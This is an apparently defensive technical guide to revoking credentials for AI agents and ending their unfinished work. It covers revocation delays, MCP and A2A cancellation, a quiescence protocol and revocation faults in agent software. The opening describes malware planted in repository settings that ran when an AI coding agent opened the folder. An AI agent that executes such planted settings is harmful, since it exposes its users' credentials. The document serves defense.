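In August 2026, an attacker published infected versions of keyv and cacheable, two widely used families of JavaScript packages. The malware stole credentials and used them to infect other packages. The source repository also contained settings that ran the malware when a person opened the folder in certain code editors or when an AI coding agent opened it. An agent asked to look at the code could therefore have exposed every credential on its machine.

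The malware also left behind a program that tried the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) explains that this program did nothing while the token worked. Once GitHub refused the token, the program ran a command that the attacker chose and could change remotely. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes an incident in which the command would have deleted the developer's home directory.

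Marinho recommends disconnecting the machine from the network first. The program then gets no reply from GitHub, so it doesn't run the command, and it can't send out any more stolen data. The machine should stay switched on, because its memory may contain evidence. The responder then copies the evidence, removes the malware and revokes the credentials. The first credential to revoke is the token used to publish packages, because the malware spreads through it.

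Cleaning a machine can take hours, and a thief can use copied credentials from elsewhere in the meantime. By Marinho's reasoning, someone could revoke a payment key or a GitHub token from another computer while the infected one is offline. That should be safe as long as nobody reconnects the infected machine before cleaning it and no other machine is running the same program. Marinho's order is more cautious, and it makes sense for credentials that can't do much harm while the machine is being cleaned.

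### How long a deleted key keeps working

In Leon's ten trials with deleted Google API keys, the revocation window lasted between about 8 and 23 minutes, and the keys didn't stop working gradually. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of requests in one trial and 5% in another. Leon attributes this to how deletions spread across Google's servers, some of which reject the key within seconds while others take many minutes. An attacker only has to keep sending requests until one reaches a server that still accepts the key.

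The share of requests accepted also varied by location. In five further trials, Leon sent requests at the same time from rented servers in three Google regions. In the first minute of one trial, Google accepted 82% of requests from the eastern US, 60% from Europe and 32% from Southeast Asia. Over the whole window, the median share accepted was 22% for the Asian server and about 49% for each of the others. The cause isn't clear from outside, because a request from a server in Singapore may not go to a Google server in Singapore.

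Other credentials stop working much sooner.

| Change | Approximate delay | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a Google API key | 16 minutes (median) | Leon |
| Deleting a newer type of Gemini API key | 1 minute | Leon |
| Disabling a Microsoft Entra user | 14 seconds | Kabinet |
| Deleting a Google service account key | 5 seconds | Leon |
| Disabling a Google service account | 5 seconds | Kabinet |
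| Changing permissions on AWS | 4 seconds | Agavriloae |

Kabinet's figures are rough because they come from small tests on a personal blog, but the median delay for Google's API keys is about 240 times the delay on AWS. Leon saw the same slow deletion with keys for Google's maps and database services, so the delay seems to depend on the type of credential rather than the service it opens. Google's faster credentials also operate at very large scale, which suggests the company could speed up the slow ones.

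As Leon understood Google's initial reply, the company considered the delay a known property of its system, not a security issue that needed fixing. Google has since reopened the report, but Leon's page doesn't mention a fix. Leon recommends assuming that deleting one of these keys takes 30 minutes. A broker that issues them on short leases has to allow for the delay too, since a 30-minute lease could give almost 53 minutes of access.

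During the window, the owner can watch for misuse. Google's console graphs requests by credential, and successful requests with the deleted key still appear there. Refused requests from all of the project's deleted keys appear together under the label `apikey:UNKNOWN`, so an investigator can't tell whether a thief is still trying the stolen key or an old program is using one the firm deleted last year. Google Cloud's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys* explains how to find a key's ID and filter usage by it. The ID is easiest to find while the key is still in the console's list, so the owner should write it down before deleting it.

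A deleted Google API key can also be restored from the console. If an attacker may have administrator access, the owner should check later that the key is still deleted.

There is no agreed limit on how long revocation may take. Honea (2026), in *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, proposes an open standard under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying" within sixty seconds of being found. The word "dying" is loose enough that a Google API key could meet the standard one minute after deletion and still work for another twenty minutes.

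### The firm's Friday evening

Suppose the employee leaves at 17:00, the manager has the inventory ready, and administrators for all four services are available. The manager disconnects the assistant's server from the network but leaves it running, then copies the mail refresh token and the code-host token from its disk, because the issuers may need the exact strings to revoke them.

The assistant can't make any more requests after 17:00. The later times in the table apply to copies of the credentials elsewhere, such as those in the server backup or held by the research sub-agent, which in this example runs on another machine. The times of the orders and all the windows are assumptions. The 23 minutes for the cloud provider comes from Leon's slowest trial, and the 60 minutes for mail is the worst case for a self-contained access token.

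| Order sent | Credential | Assumed window | Last moment a service could accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:05 | Cloud API key | 23 minutes | 17:28 |
| 17:07 | Payment key | 1 minute | 17:08 |
| 17:09 | Code-host token | 1 minute | 17:10 |
| 17:11 | Mail grant | 60 minutes | 18:11 |
| 17:15 | Research token | 23 minutes | 17:38 |

At 17:13, between the last two orders, the administrators end the employee's open sessions at all four services.

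The cloud API key is revoked first but can still create credentials until 17:28, so the cloud administrator has to check the provider's list again after that time. If the list at 17:30 shows a token created at 17:27, the administrator revokes it immediately, but it could still work until 17:53. An organisation-wide deny rule covering the key and everything created with it would avoid this second round of revocation, if the provider offers one.

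The billing script stops at about 17:08 because it shares the payment key. The payment administrator creates a new key for the script and installs it at 17:20, after checking that the script's machine is clean. On a Friday evening, twelve minutes without billing probably costs the firm very little. If the administrator had instead rotated the key with the longest overlap that Stripe allows, anyone with the old key could have issued refunds until 17:07 the following Friday.

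Access through the mail grant lasts longest after revocation, although revoking it took no more effort than revoking the others. With Google, the wait may be much shorter, because revoking the refresh token also revokes the access tokens issued with it. If a provider's mail servers don't check for revocation, the firm can only wait for the last token to expire or ask the provider to suspend the mailbox.

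### Testing that a credential no longer works

To test a revocation, the manager first confirms that a harmless request, such as listing one file, succeeds with the credential. If the same request fails after the revocation, a typing mistake or a missing permission is less likely to be the cause. The manager should send the request straight to the service from a clean machine, because an agent's own software may report a credential as revoked when it isn't, or the reverse.

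One refused request is weak evidence. In the trial where Google accepted 5% of requests after one minute, a single test would have failed 95% of the time, although an attacker who kept trying would soon have got in. If servers still accept a share p of requests, and each request has the same independent chance, the probability that n tests in a row all fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each test has a 5% chance of succeeding, 20 tests would all fail about 36% of the time. Bringing that below 5% takes 59 tests, or about 15 seconds at four requests a second.

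Real requests aren't independent, so even 59 refusals can mislead. Requests from one computer may keep reaching the same few servers, which may have received the deletion early. In Leon's regional trials, someone testing from Singapore would have seen far more refusals than someone testing from the US. The manager should test from at least two regions and repeat the test over the whole expected window. Any success means the key is still live, and the manager should restart the count of refusals.

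For the cloud API key, the manager could send a short burst of requests every few minutes from 17:05 until 17:35, which matches Leon's 30-minute rule. The manager should test the mail token until 18:11, using the last access token the assistant received, because a refused refresh token shows only that nobody can use it to get new access tokens. These tests require a copy of each credential, which the manager should store away from any agent and delete after testing.

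The usage records should cover the same period. A successful request that didn't come from the manager's tests means someone else has a copy, and the request's time and network address may help identify who. Neither check covers work that a service accepted earlier, such as a refund the assistant queued at 16:59.

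## Ending work that outlives the credential

Suppose the assistant asks the payment company at 16:59 to refund €40, and the company queues the refund. The firm's payment key stops working at 17:08. The company's software still pays the refund at 17:30, because it checks the key only when it accepts a request.

Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking a credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted. The service carrying out the request has to help stop it, and how much it can still prevent depends on how far the work has got. The payment company may be able to withdraw a queued refund, but nobody can recall a customer file that the assistant has already sent.

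### What each kind of stop leaves open

Someone who wants to stop an agent can revoke its token, cancel its task or shut down its process.

| Action | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking the token | New requests with that token | Requests already accepted, and credentials derived from the token |
| Cancelling the task | Perhaps the task itself | Work the task handed to other agents or services |
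| Stopping the process | The program on that machine | Everything the program set up elsewhere |

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve, pass on or exercise authority. Credentials and sessions are carriers, but so is unfinished work. The firm's assistant might have left all of these behind:

| Carrier | Example | Why it can outlast the credential |
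|---|---|---|
| Queued message | A refund waiting at the payment company | The company checked the key on acceptance |
| Scheduled job | A nightly export of customer files | The job runs under its own cloud identity |
| Webhook | A notice to a sub-agent whenever someone changes the firm's code | The code host sends the notice itself |
| Reservation | Packaging that a supplier holds until Monday | Another agent can confirm the order |
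| Retry | A failed upload that a server will attempt again | The server has its own permission to upload |
| Accepted operation | A bank transfer in progress | The bank makes no further permission check |

Scheduled jobs and webhooks (addresses to which a service sends a message when a certain event occurs) need attention first because they keep creating new work. If a manager empties a queue while a nightly job is still active, the queue may be full again the next morning.

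Reservations need more care, because releasing one too early can let agents exceed a shared limit. Zhou and Zhang describe two agents that share permission to buy one item. If each checks only its own limit, they can buy two, so the first agent reserves the purchase, leaving none for the second. If a manager revokes the first agent's access and releases its reservation while its order is still going through, the second agent can buy another item. The manager should find out what happened to the order before releasing the reservation.

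### What MCP and A2A promise about cancellation

The Model Context Protocol has separate rules for ordinary requests and long-running tasks. To cancel an ordinary request, the agent's software sends the server a notice with the request's ID or, over a web connection, closes the response stream. The server should then stop work, but it may ignore the notice if it has already finished or can't cancel the request. Disconnecting the agent's machine may therefore cancel some of its requests.

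The agent's software should also ignore any reply that arrives after it cancels a request. The transcript may therefore show the request as cancelled even though the refund went through.

For longer work, a server can return a task ID, which the agent's software uses to check progress later. The July 2026 revision moved these tasks from the protocol's experimental core to an optional extension (Model Context Protocol (2026)). The software can resume checking after a crash, so losing the connection doesn't end the task. To stop it, the software has to send a separate cancellation request, which Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server only to acknowledge. The server decides "whether and when to honor it", and the task may still run to completion.

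The final status can also mislead. "Cancelled" means the task stopped before completion, so a batch of twenty refunds could be marked "cancelled" after twelve were paid. "Completed" includes tool calls that returned an error. The manager has to read the result and compare it with the payment company's records.

Finding the tasks is harder than cancelling them, because the extension has no command for listing them. Model Context Protocol's *2663 tasks extension*, the proposal behind it, explains that many servers can't tell which tasks belong to which caller, so a list could expose one user's tasks to another. On such a server, the task ID is the only protection. Anyone who copies it may be able to read the results or cancel the task, so the manager should store task IDs as carefully as keys.

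The specification advises the agent's software to save task IDs, but it also allows the software to delete everything it has stored about a task as soon as it sends a cancellation request. The manager should therefore copy the IDs before cancelling anything.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different vendors give each other tasks. Under A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a server asked to cancel a task will try to cancel it but may not succeed. A2A also has a command that lists the tasks the authenticated caller may see. If the assistant's tasks are visible only with its own credential, revoking that credential first would also prevent the manager from seeing them.

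An A2A agent can ask another agent to report progress to a webhook. The webhook setup has to last until the task finishes or someone deletes it, and it can include login details that the remote agent uses to send reports. The remote agent's operator may therefore have a credential for the firm's own server, and that credential belongs in the inventory.

Products that implement A2A don't necessarily guarantee more than the protocol does. Google's documentation for one cancellation command says that, if the agent supports cancellation, users should expect no more updates about the task. But a task could stop sending updates and still have an effect. *Cancel Agent Task*, in the documentation for the Agno agent framework, warns that a "canceled" reply doesn't prove an active worker has stopped. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that stop controls in common agent frameworks did not always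 halt effects already under way.

Both protocols are right to guarantee no more than this, since no server can undo an email that has reached its recipient. But an operator who needs to know that the work has ended must get evidence from another source.

### A shared worker with a queued refund

Cancelling the task, revoking the token and stopping the process can all succeed without stopping the work. Zhu and Wang show this with a worker that acts under two independent grants. If we adapt their example to the firm, the support agent has grant A, the billing agent has grant B, and both send jobs to the same worker program.

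1. Under grant A, the support agent reserves €40 at the payment company and queues a message telling the worker to complete the refund.
2. The manager cancels the support agent's task and receives a success message.
3. The manager revokes the support agent's token.
4. The support agent's process exits.
5. The worker reads the queued message and turns the reservation into a refund.

The refund can still happen after step 4, because the payment company had already accepted the reservation and the worker has its own way to complete it. The manager has three accurate reports at that point and could easily conclude from them that the refund won't happen.

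Shutting down the worker would stop the refund, but it would also stop the invoices the worker sends under grant B. Leaving it running would let a refund that began under grant A go through using the worker's permission under grant B. VERA's rule would correctly preserve the worker's access through grant B, but it doesn't cover jobs the worker already received under grant A.

### Zhu and Wang's protocol

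The proposed solution is root-scoped quiescence. "Quiescence" means that nothing further can happen, and "root-scoped" means that this claim covers only one original source of authority, here grant A.

1. The firm's permission ledger retires the grant's current epoch, which is a version number. If grant A is at epoch 7, nobody can issue, extend or delegate permission under epoch 7 any more. The ledger also fixes a list of every service the grant can reach and every message already sent under it.
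2. Each provider installs a block, which Zhu and Wang call a fence, at its last permission check before an operation takes effect. From then on, it refuses anything that relies on epoch 7. It issues a receipt for each relevant operation it accepted before the block.
3. A coordinator accounts for every message in transit. Either a known job accepted the message, a block refused it, or it expired under a deadline that the system enforces.
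4. Shared work can continue only if another valid grant covers it. The system makes a new authorization decision under that grant, for exactly the same operation.
5. Each provider signs a statement of what it found, and a verifier combines the statements into a verdict.

Retiring the epoch doesn't by itself stop work that is already under way. Suppose the ledger retires epoch 7 at 17:00:00, and the payment company installs its block four seconds later. The company accepts the refund if the worker submits it at 17:00:02, and later issues a receipt, but refuses it if the worker submits it at 17:00:05. The company's own log determines whether the refund or the block came first, so its clock doesn't have to agree with the ledger's.

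The coordinator tracks messages by ID because a message in transit can be missing from both providers' reports. If one provider checks its outbox just after sending a message and the other checks its inbox just before the message arrives, both can correctly report nothing pending. Comparing the totals sent and received wouldn't be reliable either, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

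The system records the smallest sets of grants that would permit each job, and which set the job used, so it can decide whether shared work may continue when a grant is retired. If either grant A or grant B is enough for the refund, the sets are {A} and {B}, and a job that used {A} can switch to {B}. If the refund needs both grants, the only set is {A, B}, and the job can't continue once grant A is retired. Switching the worker's job to grant B doesn't switch the jobs it has passed to sub-agents, and each of those needs its own decision.

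This design also handles a request that is still running when its permission ends, a case that PORTICO's single-request test system avoided. The drawback is that every provider must track which grant and epoch each operation relies on, and check them just before the operation takes effect.

### Ended, not ended, or cannot be determined

The verifier returns one of three verdicts.

- **Ended** requires a complete set of provider statements, a working block at every required point, and an account of every job and message. Zhu and Wang call this verdict "quiescent".
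- **Not ended** means that the verifier has found something specific, such as an open job, a message with no outcome, or an operation that a provider accepted after its block.
- **Cannot be determined** means that evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, but the verifier hasn't found any work that is definitely live.

Suppose the payment company reports an open refund job and the mail provider doesn't reply. The verdict is "not ended", because one open job is enough, whatever the mail provider would have reported. Once the refund job closes, the verdict becomes "cannot be determined" until the mail provider answers. A timeout, repeated unanswered queries or the agent's own assurance can't change it to "ended".

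Separating "not ended" from "cannot be determined" is useful because the two verdicts call for different responses. The manager can close a particular job if the verdict is "not ended", but has to get better evidence or isolate the provider if it is "cannot be determined". A system with only "success" and "failure" would probably report a timeout as one or the other, and a mistaken "success" could leave a refund running over the weekend.

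After a verdict of "ended", other work can continue under other grants, and anything a provider accepted before its block remains in effect. If the payment company had already accepted the €40 refund, the verdict could be "ended" while the money was on its way to the customer. Getting it back would be a new operation that someone has to authorise.

A drawback of caution is that the firm may never get an "ended" verdict for a grant if one provider shuts down permanently without supplying its evidence. If the work only summarises files, the firm may reasonably accept the uncertainty, as long as it doesn't record the work as ended.

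### Why some providers can't be certified

Some providers offer no way to query or block unfinished work, no guaranteed expiry and no receipt for the final outcome. Zhu and Wang prove that nobody outside such a provider can reliably certify that the work has ended.

A firm that has used an outside translation service could be in either of two situations. In the first, its job has finished and nothing remains of it. In the second, a delayed callback still has the old authority and will send customer files to another company on Monday. The service's replies and all the firm's other evidence are the same in both.

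A verifier with identical evidence must reach the same verdict in both versions. Reporting "ended" would be wrong in the second, but a verifier that never reports it can't recognise that the first has finished. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the chance of each verdict would also be the same in both versions. The verifier can therefore only safely report "cannot be determined".

Only the provider has the missing information, so neither more logging by the firm nor a more capable model would solve this. The provider may not need all four features, though. If it guaranteed that every job and anything derived from it would expire within 24 hours, the firm could wait a day. A firm should ask about this before connecting an agent, when it can still choose another provider.

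### Tests without live providers

Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases on their own software, and all produced the expected outcome. A separate worker process submitted harmless records that stood in for refunds and other effects, and no test contacted a real provider or moved money.

The most informative cases compare three ways of stopping the same kind of operation. In each case, the worker scheduled the operation, acknowledged a request to cancel it, and then submitted it anyway.

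| Action besides cancellation | Late operations accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 2 |
| Retiring the epoch | 1 of 1 |
| Retiring the epoch and installing a block | 0 of 2 |

The block caused the difference in results. It also worked in one case where the researchers restarted the system and in another where a process had loaded its permissions before the epoch ended. In two cases with missing evidence, the result was correctly "cannot be determined".

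The researchers also wrote a separate program to check the recorded traces. Its results matched all 17 outcomes, and it rejected all 44 traces that they had deliberately altered. After each change, they recalculated the hashes that would normally reveal tampering, so the program could detect the change only from inconsistencies in the events. One altered trace, for example, showed an agent sending a message after the ledger had fixed its list of messages.

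The same two researchers designed the protocol, chose the cases and made the alterations, so the perfect scores mainly show that the software follows the design. They don't show that a payment company or mail provider could implement the protocol, or would want to. The broader guarantee comes from a mathematical proof, which assumes that the list of services is complete and that every provider enforces its block correctly. If the list omits even one webhook, an "ended" verdict could be false.

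### Clearing up by hand

A small firm has no such ledger and can't install a block inside its payment company, but it can apply much of the same reasoning with an administrator's login and a spreadsheet.

1. Copy the IDs of tasks, scheduled jobs, webhooks, reservations and orders from the assistant's files and the broker's log. On Friday evening, the assistant's server is offline but still running, so this information is available.
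2. Check each service from an administrator account for work that the assistant's files don't mention. If a service shows tasks only to the credential that created them, use that credential from a clean machine to make the list just before revoking it.
3. Turn off scheduled jobs and webhooks, then cancel queued work. Release each reservation only after finding out what happened to the operation that needed it.
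4. Use the nearest equivalent of a block. The payment company may let an administrator pause refunds, and the cloud provider may support a deny rule. If the firm has a broker, it can refuse every request under the assistant's ID, including those from old queues.
5. If someone still needs a job, create it again under that person's permission. Changing the owner's name on the old job could leave the assistant's credential or instructions inside it.
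6. Record a verdict and the evidence for each item, and set a time to check anything unresolved.

A broker can't stop a refund that the payment company has already accepted, or a job that contacts a service directly.

Suppose the assistant had also sent customer files to an outside translation agent. By 18:30 on Friday, the manager's list might look like this:

| Remaining work | What the manager found | Verdict |
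|---|---|---|
| Refund queued at 16:59 | The payment company paid it once, at 17:30, and has no other refunds waiting | Ended, but the refund stands |
| Nightly export | The manager disabled the job, and no run is in progress | Ended |
| Code-host webhook | The manager deleted it, but one notice is still waiting for a retry | Not ended |
| Translation task | The agent replied "canceled", but its operator offers no list of unfinished work | Cannot be determined |

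The overall verdict is "not ended" because the notice is still waiting. The manager can ask the code host to cancel it, or block it at the receiving server if the firm controls that server. Once the notice is cancelled or blocked, the translation task still prevents an overall verdict of "ended".

The manager can ask the translation company to confirm in writing that it has stopped the job, deleted the files and removed any webhook for the task. The firm can't verify this confirmation, so the verdict shouldn't change, but the confirmation makes a named person at the company responsible for checking. Until the reply arrives, the manager should block any callbacks the company sends to the firm's servers and assume it still has the files.

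## How revocation has failed in released agent software

Like the translation company's confirmation, a message from the firm's own software can be wrong. A manager can revoke every credential in the right order and still leave access open because a program didn't carry out the revocation. Developers and researchers report such faults in security advisories, public notices that usually list the affected versions and the release that fixed the fault. Most of these faults get a number in CVE, an international catalogue, and GitHub adds its own numbers, which begin with GHSA.

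Some of the failures below involved agent software, while others involved services that agents use.

| Product | What it is | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Agent platform | Devices and tokens kept access after revocation |
| Langflow | Framework for building agents | Users could delete each other's keys |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | An attacker who has altered its settings can capture replacement tokens |
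| Some MCP servers | Programs that connect agents to tools | Sessions kept working after deletion |
| NocoDB | Database software an agent might use | Tokens kept working after a password change |
| Drift | Hosted chat service that held customers' credentials | The first revocation missed some of the stolen tokens |

### OpenClaw connections that stayed open

OpenClaw's gateway stores the credentials that the agent uses elsewhere and also issues its own tokens. A phone, laptop or browser has to pair with the gateway before it can connect, and then receives a device token. Whoever controls a paired device may be able to give the agent orders, and so use the agent's credentials without copying them.

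Devices connect to the gateway over a WebSocket, which stays open so both sides can send messages at any time. Three advisories from spring 2026 describe the same mistake. When an operator revoked or replaced a token, the gateway updated its records but left existing connections open.

| Fault | What the operator did | Last affected version | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34503 | Removed a device or revoked its token | 2026.3.24 | 2026.3.28 |
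| CVE-2026-41356 | Replaced a device's token | 2026.3.28 | 2026.3.31 |
| GHSA-5h3f-885m-v22w (also CVE-2026-42421) | Replaced the gateway token that several devices shared | 2026.4.1 | 2026.4.8 |

Suppose the departing employee had paired a phone with the firm's assistant, and the manager revoked the phone's token to remove the phone but keep the assistant running. According to GCVE's *OpenClaw's device removal and token revocation do not terminate active WebSocket sessions* (2026), the phone could keep using its open connection until it had to reconnect, even though the manager would reasonably believe it was locked out. The advisory gives no upper limit on how long the connection could last. In the fixed version, the gateway disconnects the device when the operator revokes its token.

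An operator who updated to 2026.3.28 to get that fix still had the fault in token replacement. Corgea's *OpenClaw* reproduces the maintainers' assessment of this second fault, which they rated as low severity and called a "post-compromise revocation gap", meaning that an attacker would already need a working token. That requirement makes an attack less likely, but operators often replace a token because they suspect that someone has stolen it and want to shut that person out.

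Replacing the shared gateway token has the widest effect, since it should lock out everyone who connected with the old one. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the developers added tests for this fault before publishing the advisory. OpenClaw's version numbers follow the date, so the three fixes came out within about two weeks. The developers seem to have fixed each command as someone reported it, so all three commands are worth testing.

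An operator can run this check with a spare device:

1. Pair the device, connect it and confirm that a harmless request works, such as listing the agent's sessions.
2. Revoke the device's token from another device.
3. Repeat the request over the same connection, without reloading the page or restarting the app.

The gateway should have closed the connection. Reloading would invalidate the test because it opens a new connection, which even the faulty versions refuse. The operator should then repeat the test after replacing a device token and after replacing the shared token. If any request succeeds, the operator can restart the gateway to close every open connection, as a temporary measure until they can update.

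### Old tokens and restored permissions

OpenClaw can take orders from Mattermost, a workplace chat program, through slash commands, which are messages that begin with "/". Mattermost sends each command with a token that shows where it came from. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), versions before 2026.4.24 kept accepting an old token after an operator had replaced it, until the part of OpenClaw that monitors Mattermost refreshed.

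According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-49028* (2026), this fault, CVE-2026-53824, let someone with the old token keep running slash commands for a short time. The delay resembles the slow deletion of Google's API keys, except that the operator could end it by restarting or refreshing the monitor, which OffSeq's *OpenClaw* recommends after replacing the token on older versions. *OpenClaw* reports no known attacks that used the fault, and neither entry gives the length of the delay.

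To check for this fault, the operator can keep a copy of the old token, replace it in Mattermost and OpenClaw, and then send a harmless command with the old one. OpenClaw should refuse the command. The operator has to run this test immediately after replacing the token, because the monitor may refresh within minutes and hide the fault.

CVE-2026-53843 could undo a revocation. Some paired devices serve as nodes, where the agent can run commands or use the device's functions. A node has its own token, but the same device may also have a session with permission to handle pairing. According to CIRCL's *OpenClaw* (2026), that session could restore the node's access after the operator had revoked its token, even though the operator would have expected the device to need a new approval.

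Only a device that had already paired legitimately could do this, and a stranger couldn't use the fault to add a new device. Version 2026.5.26 fixed the fault. Updating may not be enough for operators who revoked a node token on an earlier version, because the old session could still be active. According to the advisory, they should restart the gateway, remove the device and pair it again.

The operator can test this on a spare device by revoking its node token while leaving its other session open, then trying to reconnect it as a node. The gateway should require a new approval. The operator should check the list of nodes again a few minutes later, in case the device has reconnected without approval.

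Positive Technologies' *CVE-2026-53852* describes how, before version 2026.4.25, a device that asked to pair again with an empty list of scopes could skip a check and keep or regain broader permissions than the operator intended. An operator can test for this by recording a test device's permissions, reducing them, sending such a request and checking whether the permissions have changed. Anyone who followed the advice to pair a device again on an older version should also check the permissions it received.

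### Whom OpenClaw expects operators to trust

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that one gateway should serve one operator or a team whose members trust each other. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate machines. Several advisories refer to this model when they describe a fault's limits. To exploit the connection faults or the node fault, for example, an attacker needed access that the operator had once granted, so a stranger on the internet could not have exploited them without first gaining that access.

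Within an OpenClaw gateway, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's permission to use them. By default, the agent can also run commands on the gateway's machine and on paired nodes without asking for approval. Operators can give teammates different roles within these limits, but OpenClaw describes the roles as guardrails for people who work together and does not claim that they isolate users from one another.

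When someone leaves a team or loses a phone, the operator uses revocation to remove that person from the trusted group. If the revocation fails, someone the operator no longer trusts keeps a trusted member's full access. These faults were probably minor for a person using OpenClaw alone on one computer, but a firm with staff turnover had more to lose, even if it followed the trust model exactly.

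### NocoDB's empty revocation function

NocoDB is software for building databases that look like spreadsheets. An agent could use it to look up customer records through an OAuth grant. People who find an intruder in their account usually change the password and expect that to remove the intruder.

Before version 2026.05.1, changing, recovering or resetting a NocoDB password didn't revoke the user's OAuth tokens. The password code called a function named `revokeAllOAuthTokensByUser`, but the function was an empty placeholder, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-53926 Detail*. An intruder who had set up an OAuth grant while in the account could keep using that grant after the owner changed the password. A developer reading the password code would have had to open the function to find that it was empty.

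The fault would also have affected the small firm if its assistant had used NocoDB. The manager might have changed the departed employee's password and assumed that this disconnected the assistant, but its access and refresh tokens would have kept working. In the fixed version, the function deletes the tokens and clears NocoDB's stored record of which ones are valid, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-49060* (2026).

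NocoDB had an earlier fault of the same kind. Corgea's *NocoDB's Refresh Tokens Not Revoked on Password Reset* describes a password reset that invalidated a user's access tokens but left the refresh tokens for NocoDB's own logins working. Changing the password or signing out deleted the refresh tokens, so testing only those two actions would have missed the fault.

To test whether NocoDB ends an app's access after a password change, a tester can approve a test app on a spare account, change the password, and try the app's access token and then its refresh token. NocoDB should refuse both. The tester should approve the app again and repeat the test for a forgotten password and for a reset, since each route could fail separately. The same test works for any service that promises to end an app's access after a password change, but not every service promises that.

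### MCP servers that confirm a deletion but keep the session

From March to November 2025, revisions of the Model Context Protocol let a server give an agent's software a session ID to include with each request. The software could end the session with a DELETE request. Bright Security's *MCP Lack of Session Invalidation* describes servers that return a success code but keep accepting the old ID. The operator would believe the session had ended, while anyone with a copy of the ID might still be able to use the server's tools.

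Bright Security sells security testing, and its page explains a test without naming an affected product or version. The page shows what can go wrong, but not how often. A copied session ID shouldn't be enough to get into a server that also requires a valid access token with every request.

Some servers didn't check whether the token and the session belonged to the same user. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) reports this fault in versions before 1.27.2 of MCP's Python toolkit for building servers. Someone with their own valid token and a copied session ID could send messages in another user's session. If such a server also kept sessions after confirming their deletion, the session's owner couldn't have shut that person out by ending it.

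A leftover session entry doesn't always give access. In another fault in the Python toolkit, a DELETE request ended the session but left its entry in the server's memory. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* treats this as a way to use up the server's memory, because the entries accumulate. GitLab's *Unbounded session retention in StreamableHTTPTransport allows memory exhaustion via initialize flood* (2026) describes a related problem in MCP's Ruby toolkit, where sessions never expired by default and only a DELETE request removed them. If an agent crashed before sending one, its session would remain.

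To fix false deletion, Bright Security tells developers to remove the session before reporting success and to pass the deletion to every machine that runs the server. It also suggests ending sessions after, for example, 15 minutes without use or 8 hours in total, to limit the effect of a missed deletion.

An operator can check an older server as follows:

1. Send a harmless request with the session ID and a valid access token, and confirm that it works.
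2. Send the DELETE request and note the reply.
3. Repeat the harmless request several times with the same ID and token.

The server should refuse every repeated request, whichever of its machines answers.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, so a request that succeeds after a DELETE doesn't always indicate a fault. The protocol's *Streamable HTTP* says that a server supporting only this revision should answer DELETE with status 405 (method not allowed) and ignore any session ID. LangChain's *Terminate Session* documents a server that keeps no sessions, so DELETE does nothing. A later request to such a server succeeds because the access token is still valid, and the operator has to revoke the token to end access.

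Some servers will still need to keep information between requests. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog (2026), they should create a handle and have the agent's software send it back in a tool call. A server that accepts a handle without checking who sent it could have the same fault as the Python toolkit, so the test for deleted sessions is worth repeating with handles.

### Langflow keys that other users could delete

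Revocation can also fail by letting users revoke keys that aren't theirs. Langflow, a framework for building agents, lets users create API keys to connect other programs to it. Before deleting a key, Langflow checked that the requester was logged in but not that they owned the key. Corgea's *Langflow is Missing Ownership Verification in API Key Deletion (IDOR)* explains that this flaw, CVE-2026-33053, let any user who learned or guessed the ID of another user's key delete it.

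A key's owner would have believed that only they or an administrator could revoke it. An attacker could have deleted another user's key and stopped their agent mid-task. The advisory also lists account takeover as a possible result, but doesn't explain how deleting a key would let anyone into the account. Langflow's key IDs are long and hard to guess, so an attacker would probably have needed to find one in a log or on a shared screen.

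The fault also makes audits less reliable. If a key disappears from a user's list, the auditor can't assume that its owner revoked it, and should look for the request that revoked it.

The recommended fix is for Langflow to compare the key's owner with the logged-in user and refuse the request if they differ. The advisory links to release 1.7.2 but doesn't list the affected versions, so testing for the flaw is more reliable than checking the version number. On a test installation, an operator can create two ordinary accounts, log in to one and try to delete the other's key by its ID. Langflow should refuse, and the key should still work.

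### Why advisories can't show how common these faults are

Most of the advisories above concern OpenClaw. Researchers at several organisations, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, looked for faults in it, and its developers published the findings. A project without advisories may have fewer faults or may have had fewer people looking, so the advisories don't show that OpenClaw's revocation is worse than its competitors'. A fair comparison would require running the same revocation tests on a broad sample of agent software and reporting both the failures and the passes.

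Developers also decide which reports deserve an advisory. OpenClaw's trust model lists several kinds of report that the project closes without action. One kind describes how an agent outside a sandbox can, by default, read the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway. A firm might consider this serious, but it won't appear in a count of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities. Companies that host agents can also repair their own servers without telling anyone.

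The details of an advisory can also be uncertain. OSV's *Incomplete WebSocket Session Termination on Device Removal and Token Revocation* (2026) lists affected versions of OpenClaw back to 0.1.0 because the entry doesn't identify the version that introduced the fault. GitLab scores the severity of the Mattermost token fault at 5.3 out of 10, while Positive Technologies scores it at 6.5. These scores estimate how much harm a fault could do, not whether anyone has exploited it.

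Advisories can also arrive late. Version 2026.4.24 fixed the Mattermost fault in April, but Positive Technologies published its entry on June 12 and GitLab on July 2. An operator who updated OpenClaw only after reading about a fault could have run the faulty version for weeks after the fix. Operators should install updates regularly and check OpenClaw's own list on GitHub for revocation faults published since July.

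### The stolen Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, a thief used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, a chat service for company websites, to copy data from many companies. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts at Salesforce, Google and other services. Drift kept its customers' credentials in one place, as a hosted agent platform might, so the thief didn't need to trick an agent.

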